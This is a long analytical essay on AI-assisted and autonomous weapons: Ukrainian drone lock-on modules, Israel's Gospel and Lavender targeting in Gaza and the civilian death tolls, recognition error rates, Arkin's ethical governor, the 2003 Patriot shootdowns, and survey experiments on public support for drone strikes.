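The radio link to an FPV drone tends to fail near the end of the flight. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings block the signal, and vehicle-mounted jammers are strongest at close range. Software can then take over the steering, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation. The operator marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good. An onboard computer stores what the target looks like, finds it in each new frame, and steers to keep it centred in the view. If the link drops, the drone keeps flying towards what the operator marked.

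According to CSIS, this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells a module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The hit rates come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom have products to sell, so the real improvement may be smaller.

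In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown a good deal since. The Institute for the Study of War noted in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer who works with Ukraine's National Guard described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and guidance at the end of the flight.

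By the ICRC's definition, drones with these lock-on modules are still not autonomous weapons, but the operator may lose the chance to call off the attack. Early modules locked on at about 300 metres, while CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72. The crew that hit the train at Grdelica had less than eight seconds. Locking on from farther away protects the drone against jamming over a greater distance, but it also leaves more time for a child to walk up to the vehicle after the operator has lost the video feed.

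Higher hit rates could help civilians or harm them. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones and 150 hit. If software raises the hits to 750 and the unit still launches 1,000, any mistakes in choosing targets also multiply by five. If the unit only ever had 150 targets, it can launch 200 drones instead, and far fewer stray ones come down in fields and gardens. The second outcome requires the army to run out of targets, which is unlikely on a front where targets are plentiful and both sides are short of nearly everything else.

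Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a hair-thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands instead of a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these have gone from about a fifth of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses to 70 per cent. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but the operator has to stay within a cable's length of the target. Armies that say they need autonomy because of jamming therefore have an alternative, but it gives them less reach and puts their own operators in some danger, which raises a fairly exact modern version of Walzer's question.

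### Gaza: more targets and looser limits

Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then an invasion. Yuval Abraham, a journalist for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, made Israel's targeting software widely known.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said before the war that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had produced 100 in a day, half of which the army struck. Another program, Lavender, lists people. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the program scored Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The list held as many as 37,000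 names, and its length changed with the score that commanders required. The officers recalled constant pressure for more targets.

According to these officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although the army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong. At that speed one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 working days. Another program reported when a listed man entered his family home, which was the easiest place to bomb him. For junior militants the army used cheap unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, because it did not want to use up its stock of expensive ones on unimportant people. Soldiers' safety played little part in that choice.

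The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and commanders had to weigh the expected civilian harm every time. The denial that it used such a system is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. He also stressed that people made the decisions. On independent review, the military was describing its rules and Abraham's sources were describing what they did, so both accounts could be accurate, as with the American rules for opening fire in Iraq.

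The evidence on permitted civilian deaths is better, because a second investigation reached similar figures. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and on some occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), published in The New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. An order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and only rarely ten or more. A cap of 500 endangered civilians a day, set on 8 October, was removed two days later. The army tightened the rules from November but did not return to the old ones. It acknowledged that the rules had changed after 7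 October and maintained that its attacks were lawful.

Comparing three Israeli campaigns helps to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the limits on strikes. Israel was already using the Gospel in its eleven-day air campaign in May 2021. The target counts come from the Israeli military, and the death tolls, which include fighters, come from the UN or the Gaza health ministry.

| | 2014, 51 days | 2021, 11 days | 2023, first 35 days |
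|---|---|---|---|
| Targets struck | 5,000–6,000 | about 1,500 | about 15,000 |
| Targets struck per day | about 100–120 | about 140 | about 430 |
| Palestinians killed | about 2,250 | about 260 | about 11,000 |
| Killed per target | about 0.4 | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |

Israel used the software in 2021 and struck slightly more targets per day than in 2014, but killed fewer people per target. In 2023, with the same kind of software and much looser limits, the daily number of targets tripled and deaths per target rose to about four times the 2021 level. The increase in deaths per target must therefore come mostly from human decisions, including the limits, the choice of bombs, and the practice of attacking men at home. The comparison is rough. The ground invasion began during the 35 days covered by the 2023 figures, so tanks and artillery caused some of the deaths, and the ministry's early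 count missed people under the rubble.

The software contributed more to the number of attacks. An army can apply a limit of 20 civilians every night for weeks if it has a list of tens of thousands of junior members, but far less often if it has only a few hundred commanders to target. Without the software, analysts could have compiled some of those names by hand, more slowly, and Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily without any list of people. But the effects of looser limits and longer lists multiply, because looser limits make each strike deadlier and longer lists allow more strikes.

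### How many of Gaza's dead were civilians

Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 70,000 deaths by the end of November 2025, several weeks after a ceasefire. Its lists do not separate fighters from civilians, and independent researchers think they are incomplete. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compared three overlapping lists, the method that Ball and colleagues used in Kosovo, and estimated 64,260 violent deaths by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had recorded about 37,900. *Violent and Nonviolent Death Tolls for the Gaza War* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed households and estimated about 75,200 by early January 2025, when the ministry had recorded fewer than 50,000.

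Three ways of estimating the civilian share give different answers.

| Method | Fighters killed | All deaths at the time | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's public claim, January 2025 | about 20,000 | about 47,000 | 57% |
| Named fighters in an Israeli intelligence database, May 2025 | about 8,900 | about 53,000 | 83% |
| Inference from the share of women, children and old people | not counted | household survey | about 75% |

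Israel never published a list that would let anyone check its figure of 20,000 fighters killed. Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025), in the Guardian article *Revealed*, reported on the database, which listed fighters as dead or probably dead. The military called the figures incorrect. The database probably misses some fighters, since people die in collapsed tunnels and buildings without being identified, so the estimate that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians is probably somewhat high.

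The last row is calculated from the household survey, in which women, children and old people account for 56 per cent of violent deaths. These groups make up roughly three-quarters of Gaza's population. If bombs killed civilians in proportion to their numbers, the same groups would make up three-quarters of the civilian dead, and civilians would be about 75 per cent of all the dead. Civilian men probably ran greater risks than their families, because they dug people out and went looking for food, which would make the true share higher. Some women and older teenagers may have been fighters, which would make it lower.

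Israel lost about 470 soldiers in the ground war in Gaza. If 57 to 83 per cent of the 70,000 deaths counted by Gaza's health ministry were civilians, between 85 and 124 civilians died for each Israeli soldier, well above the 68 that Levy calculated in 2024. The ratio has the same weaknesses as before. It fits Levy's theory of casualty-averse publics, although the Israeli public accepted more military deaths after 7 October than in earlier wars in Gaza.

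### Iran and Sudan

American forces used AI targeting aids in the 2026 war with Iran, which the two governments agreed in June to end. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift data and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) likewise describes American software as helping to detect, identify and prioritise targets while a person keeps authority over the strike. Cooper's account is the best evidence for AI targeting in any campaign of the year because it comes from the military that did it, but it does not include how long people looked at each target.

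On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had traced the strike to outdated targeting data on the site, which had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The failure resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Nobody has shown that software proposed the school as a target, but a program that ranks targets from the same old records would make the same mistake faster.

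In Sudan, the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 15 June 2026 that drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May, according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. That is over 200 a month, about three times the monthly toll of short-range drones in Ukraine in the first half of the year, but the Ukrainian figure excludes long-range drones, while Türk's covers all kinds. He also said long-range drones had destroyed aid convoys and power facilities.

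Both sides in Sudan buy or receive their drones from abroad, and drones have given the paramilitaries, who have no real air force, a way to hit cities far behind the front. In May 2025 the paramilitaries struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from their own positions. In December 2025 drones hit a kindergarten and a hospital in the town of Kalogi, and the World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children. Cheap remote weapons have probably increased the number of attacks in a war that was already under way, and the people they endanger are the attackers' own compatriots.

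AsiaOne lists Sudan among the wars in which armies have used AI-assisted weapons, but doesn't describe what the software did. Until someone recovers the electronics and publishes what they do, Sudan is evidence about cheap drones, and counting its thousand dead as victims of autonomous weapons would be a mistake.

### Weapons said to have hunted alone

In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar, who had besieged Tripoli for a year. The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The Panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator and had a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

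Many newspapers took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The panel did not claim this. It described what the weapons were programmed to do, but did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show which mode the drones were flying in. Its sentence about the convoys also covered ordinary armed drones. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features, but later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The Libyan case shows that armies had a weapon with some autonomous ability in 2020, but it is unknown whether it ever killed without a person's decision.

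Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said in June 2026 that ten of its drones had found and killed Russian soldiers at the front near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, with no human involvement after launch. He called this "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he told New Scientist his company had not repeated the trial. He said of a drone in its assigned area, "Everything it sees will be killed."

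That would make the ten drones autonomous weapons aimed at people, with a target profile as crude as a mine's. Only the choice of area protected civilians. A few hundred residents were still living in the ruins of Chasiv Yar that summer. No one can tell how close the drones flew to them, because the drones sent back no video and had no link to anyone. Any knowledge of whom the drones killed must therefore have come from someone who looked at the ground afterwards.

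Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. Ukraine officially forbids its drones to target people autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that officials at the same press conference spoke of talks with defence companies about relaxing the ban. Two months later, AsiaOne's account of the treaty talks still said that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people. The test's results are unproven, but it probably took place in some form, since the technology requires little beyond a recognition program and permission to act on it.

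Russia is also moving towards weapons of this kind. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored map images. This automates navigation, as American cruise missiles did in the 1980s, but planners still choose the targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She writes that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that analysts think recent daytime raids serve to train and calibrate such systems. It is not established whether any of the drones over Kyiv chose its own target. If any did, civilians were at greater risk than they would be along a nearly empty front line, because some three million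 people live in the city.

Weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. The UN commission built its Kherson case partly on videos that the drone units recorded and their supporters posted. If those drones had flown without a link, there would have been no videos of the people they followed.

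## Tests and accidents: can a machine tell a civilian from a fighter?

Weapons without a data link leave little evidence of whom they hit, so most of what outsiders know about how well machines tell civilians from fighters comes from experiments, simulations and accident inquiries. Much of that evidence concerns missile defences and software that advises people, and hardly any concerns autonomous weapons aimed at people. Armies also seldom publish the error rates of their recognition software.

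### Shape and status

To train recognition software, people label what appears in thousands of images, such as a tank, a lorry or a man with a rifle, and the program is adjusted until its labels match theirs. The program then labels each object it detects in a new image and attaches a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the training examples, not the probability that an attack on it would be lawful. Raising the minimum score for reporting a target spares more civilians but leaves more fighters unreported.

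Large military objects in the open are the easiest for a machine to identify. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, mentions Chinese researchers who reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying American military aircraft on runways. A warplane has a distinctive outline, civilians own nothing quite like it, and a runway is a plain background.

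Whether the law allows an attack on a person often doesn't depend on how the person looks. A farmer carrying a rifle to guard his sheep may look exactly like an insurgent carrying one to an ambush. The law protects a soldier too badly hurt to fight, but from above a wounded man in a ditch can look like a man taking aim. More training images help only if the people labelling them know who may lawfully be attacked, and they can't tell that from a photograph of the farmer.

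Identifying individuals partly avoids this problem. Wood and colleagues describe Clearview AI, a company that says it has collected two billion images of faces from Russian social media and has offered its face-matching service to Ukraine. They consider its reliability unclear. Even a correct match shows only that a man is a soldier, not whether he is trying to surrender.

### The same machine in different places

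Suppose 2,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 90 fighters and 95 of the 1,900 civilians. More than half of the people it flags are civilians, although it is right about 95 per cent of civilians.

The table keeps the system and the number of people the same and changes only the number of fighters. All the figures are invented.

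| Fighters among 2,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1,620 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| 400 | 360 | 80 | 18% |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 20 | 18 | 99 | 85% |

If a weapon attacked each flagged person separately and always killed them, the last column would also give the average number of civilian deaths per attack, from 0.006 to 0.85. With these error rates, the system flags as many civilians as fighters when there are 18 civilians for every fighter, and most towns in most wars have far more civilians per fighter than that.

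Telling civilians from targets is easier at sea than in a town. A ship's interceptor that looks for objects skimming the waves at twice the speed of sound will encounter very few civilian ones, and because a fishing boat doesn't resemble a missile, it will also raise fewer false alarms. In a town, civilians are numerous and look like the targets. An error rate measured at sea or on a test range is therefore a poor guide to how many civilians the same machine would kill in a town.

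To bring the civilian share down to 5 per cent in the district with 100 fighters, the system would have to flag only one civilian in 400 instead of one in 20. Rechecking everyone it had flagged might achieve this. If the mistakes in the two checks were unrelated, 81 fighters and about five civilians would remain flagged. But the farmer would still be carrying his rifle at the second check, so the mistakes that matter most are likely to recur.

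The error rates also change with conditions. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls autonomous systems brittle, meaning that they may outperform people in the conditions their designers expected but fail badly in others. An enemy has good reason to create conditions the designers didn't expect. If the fighters in the district learn that the software looks for rifles and start wrapping theirs in cloth, it might flag only 30 of them while still flagging 95 civilians, who don't know that they need to hide anything.

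### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who hopes that robots will hold their fire where frightened soldiers would shoot, worked with colleagues at Georgia Tech on software designed to enforce the laws of war in five steps. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. The governor sits between that software and the weapons, so nothing fires until it has checked the proposal.
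2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is a convoy, that it is inside the permitted area and that a hospital is nearby. The identification must reach a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the laws of war and some from the rules for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
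4. It looks for a rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one it also blocks the attack, so permission alone is not enough.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm, and compares that harm with the target's importance on a scale from one to five. If the harm is too great with every weapon, the robot doesn't fire.

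When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was at stake so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

Arkin's group tested a prototype in simulation, using a virtual drone that would attack any identified enemy unless the governor stopped it. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside the permitted area. The governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which its rules protected as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

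The second result shows a weakness in the design. The prototype began with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one only if the expected harm was unacceptable. The bomb had an assumed 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The drone also carried four missiles, each with an assumed danger radius of 20 feet and an assumed 20 per cent chance of success. Because the bomb passed, the governor did not have to evaluate the missiles, although a commander taking every feasible precaution would have had to.

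These scenarios show that software can apply rules to facts it already has, but not that a machine can establish those facts. The simulated drone had correctly identified the soldiers and the convoy before the governor acted, and the group acknowledged that it was assuming accurate identification would one day be possible. If an enemy surrenders, the prototype is supposed to leave him alone and call for troops to take him prisoner, which is sensible if the robot has recognized that he is surrendering.

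### Why soldiers kill civilians by mistake

An imperfect machine can still save lives if it performs better than the soldiers it replaces. CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents over two decades in which military operations harmed civilians, mostly American and allied operations in places such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts the causes into 12 pathways. Larry Lewis did much of this research and also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan.

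American commanders in Afghanistan at first assumed that civilians died because they were near real enemies. Lewis and Ilachinski found that in about half of the incidents there was no enemy at the point of attack, because soldiers had mistaken civilians for fighters. Measures based on the commanders' assumption failed between 2006 and 2008, and the number of incidents kept rising. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the American Joint Staff, goes further and calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties there.

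Some of these mistakes began with innocent behaviour that looked threatening. Troops mistook long-handled tools for weapons and shot drivers who had not understood a signal to stop. At some checkpoints soldiers warned drivers with green laser lights, which the drivers took to mean "go". A clearer signal might have prevented those shootings, but better recognition would not have, because the soldiers could already see the cars.

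In other cases forces had the right information but applied it to the wrong people. A drone crew could correctly identify a fighter's vehicle, lose it in traffic and end up following a different one. Or one unit would pass on a target's location, and another would mistake somebody else nearby for the target.

Taking more time often helped. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road used by military vehicles, as insurgents did when they planted bombs. The crew didn't have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the diggers were children. This human crew showed the patience that Arkin wants from robots.

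Taking more time before using force may have been less dangerous for soldiers than they feared. After 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan tightened its rules and training, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year and kept falling. The 2013 study found no apparent loss of military effectiveness and no increase in the force's own casualties. If that is right, some of the danger that troops had been imposing on civilians did not make the troops any safer. However, CNA had recommended some of the changes it was evaluating, and the underlying records are not public.

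CNA's figures cannot show whether machines would do better, because they cover only incidents that went wrong. They leave out the number of drivers, farmers and children whom soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, and without that number nobody can calculate a human equivalent of the 5 per cent in the invented example.

### Software that calls for a pause

Lewis and Ilachinski propose using AI to prevent mistakes rather than to select targets. One program would watch the area around a target and raise an alarm when someone walked into it. People arriving late were a common problem in the strikes on Islamic State, and drone operators can easily miss them because they often zoom in just before firing. Another program would compare the latest image with the one planners had used to estimate civilian deaths and flag changes such as two extra cars outside a house. Others would warn that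 the vehicle on the screen was no longer the one the crew had been following, or that a building carried a red cross or red crescent. Australian forces have tested software that recognizes these emblems in field experiments.

In all four tasks, the software has to notice a person, a change or a symbol, but it doesn't have to decide who is a fighter, which is the hardest question. A false alarm from a warning program also does less harm than a targeting program's mistake, because the crew loses some time and perhaps the target, whereas a civilian wrongly flagged as a target may die. A 5 per cent error rate is therefore far more tolerable in a warning program, although crews may start to ignore one that interrupts them too often.

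The two researchers think such tools might have helped to avert the Kabul strike of August 2021. An alarm about people near the car could have helped even if no program had recognized that the driver's containers held water. They did not test the idea on the drone's video, and they saw no army buying equipment mainly to protect civilians.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

CNA's research on civilian deaths grew out of its work on friendly fire. The best-documented failures of an automated weapon were also friendly fire incidents, during the invasion of Iraq. The weapon was the American Patriot system, which uses radar and software to detect and classify incoming missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the definitions of both the ICRC and the US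 Defense Department.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile while the jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), engineers had based the classification rules on radar-homing missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and the rules were so broad that a descending jet fitted them. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air picture.

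The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system, and they approved the launch, which killed both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command gave a narrower account. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the procedures themselves contributed to the shootdown.

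Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. On 2 April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades and studied the shootings for the US Army, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile, apparently locked on to a nearby American F/A-18, and killed its pilot.

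The numbers match the pattern in the invented example. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. Patriots intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. That error rate is a thousand times lower than the 5 per cent in the example, but because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, two of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

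Automation shifted risk from allied ground troops to allied airmen. Patriot batteries protected the troops, and the crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself. People also prevented more accidents. Scharre points out that every copy of a program can make the same mistake, whereas different soldiers tend to make different ones. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and friendly aircraft kept flying the same sort of approach, so if no operator had been able to stop the batteries, the fault that killed the Tornado crew could have killed others.

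After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the crews launched no more missiles in that campaign. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the army had since corrected the problems. When airmen die, their commanders want to know why, and their own side has the wreckage, the flight recorder and the witnesses. In the war on Islamic State, by contrast, investigators hardly ever even visited the sites where civilians were killed.

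### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Hawley attributes both shootings to the army's trust in an automated system that it had not prepared people to supervise. After using the Patriot in automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991, the army cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against relying on that mode in a 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then making the right decision in a minute. Crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 he still considered their training too short.

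Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

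That earlier experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), began with five practice rounds in which people judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and learned whether they were right. In the main task they made a judgement, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was sometimes wrong. The researchers used the same wording for both, so only the source differed.

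The source of the advice distorted the cadets' judgement less than the public's. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military education can teach people how far to trust software, but accept that their design cannot prove it. Training is only one possible cause, because West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were American while the public sample came from nine countries. The task was to identify aircraft, with no lives at stake, not to decide whether a man with a shovel was planting a bomb.

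Better software may make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from trusting a system too much when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A user who has seen a program identify 99 targets correctly may approve a strike on the hundredth without checking whether the people there are civilians.

Distrust of a machine can also kill civilians. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under stress, rejected that information and shot the plane down. On this account, the 290 people aboard would have lived if the crew had deferred to the machine.

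Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to judge Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. That would shift the crucial decision from the officer judging each suggestion to whoever set that level.

Armies are reducing the number of people who could catch a mistake. Before 2026, about 20 people in an American corps using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting aid, could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the system to help strike thousands of targets, and information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes.

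## Survey experiments and war games on the willingness to use force

The threshold claim is about a government's decision to fight, and faster targeting matters only after that decision. Researchers can rarely find the same real dispute with and without the safer weapon, so they write hypothetical ones. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to groups that read the same news story with one detail changed. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the cause is the changed detail or something readers inferred from it.

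Ordinary polls are less useful here. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh pointed out in The American Prospect that they measure whether Americans support drone strikes but give little idea of why.

### Drones instead of troops

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke told Americans that al-Qaeda had bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. One group read that drones would fire missiles, with no risk to American personnel. Another read that crewed aircraft, which the militants probably could not shoot down, would drop bombs, and a third read that paratroopers would carry out the attack. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment twice, once with 1,000 adults whom the polling firm YouGov had chosen to represent the population and once with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

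Many people in every group wanted the attack to go ahead. In the YouGov sample, respondents who read about paratroopers had 28 per cent lower odds of giving it the strongest support than those who read about drones. Respondents expected far fewer American casualties from a drone strike, but the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians, so the soldiers' safety probably explains the gap. Support was about the same for crewed aircraft as for drones, which suggests that Americans already thought of air war as safe. If so, removing pilots from aircraft changes public opinion much less than keeping the infantry at home, which NATO had already done over Kosovo.

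*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) first reported an experiment from early 2015 that also varied the aim of the mission. Over 3,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk each read one of twelve stories about Yemen. Depending on the story, the attack was meant to kill terrorists planning to bomb American airliners, stop the Yemeni army's atrocities against minorities, destroy missiles threatening oil tankers, or save a friendly government from rebels. The percentages below are derived from the regression results in the 2018 book and show how much lower the odds of stronger support were than for the same mission with drones.

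| Aim of the mission | Crewed aircraft instead of drones | Ground troops instead of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Kill terrorists | 21% lower (possibly chance) | 37% lower |
| Stop atrocities | no difference | 50% lower |
| Stop threats to oil tankers | 43% lower | 54% lower |
| Save a friendly government | 27% lower | 54% lower |

For the last three aims, sending troops instead of drones made respondents 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to approve. For killing terrorists, the drop was about half as large. Drones therefore raised approval most where respondents saw less at stake for their own country, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voters will reserve safe weapons for urgent causes.

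The aim of the mission still affected support more than the choice between drones and troops. Respondents supported sending troops against terrorists more strongly than they supported using drones for any of the other aims, and between 20 and 40 per cent opposed the drone strikes even though no American could die in them. Walsh and Schulzke compared the effect of drones to the consistent but modest gap between men's and women's support for force. They concluded that the critics were right that drones increase support for force but had exaggerated the size of the increase. A 15-point shift would raise support from 45 to 60 per cent, a comfortable majority, but would leave a war with 25 per cent support unpopular.

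Respondents' approval also doesn't determine what a government does. Leaders can attack without majority support and hope voters forget by the next election, or describe almost any enemy as terrorists. They may also respond to drones more strongly than voters do. Walsh and Schulzke cite research that American policymakers widely believe the public won't tolerate casualties, although the evidence for that belief is mixed. A president who overestimates the public's fear of casualties will also overestimate the political benefit of a weapon that avoids them, and a survey of voters can't detect that error.

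Later work casts doubt on even the modest effect. If leaders save drones for places that are too dangerous for infantry, people who read about drones may imagine a different mission from people who read about paratroopers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) describes three experiments that repeated the design but led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support no longer differed between the two groups. This version fits the threshold claim better, because the claim compares two weapons for the same mission. A null result can't exclude a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

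Evidence from outside the United States is mixed too. In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents also preferred drone strikes to traditional operations. Telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers made no significant difference, while moral and ethical arguments lowered their support. They may therefore have preferred drones for reasons other than soldiers' safety.

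### Soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' lives

Walsh and Schulzke also looked at whether concern for foreign civilians might restrain governments when concern for soldiers no longer does. They told people about an air attack that had killed civilians, always describing the outcome in the same words. Those told that the weapon was accurate felt more disappointment and regret than those told that it was less accurate, because people expect more of a precise weapon.

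Respondents were less concerned about the civilian deaths when the aircraft had a pilot, even though the story said that the insurgents could not attack it and the pilot was therefore in hardly any danger. Levy would expect roughly this from a public that ranks its own soldiers above foreigners. It also means that a war without soldiers could make voters more sensitive to civilian deaths, which would partly replace the restraint that drones remove. But voters would have to hear about the deaths, and the official counts from Iraq and Pakistan left out many of them.

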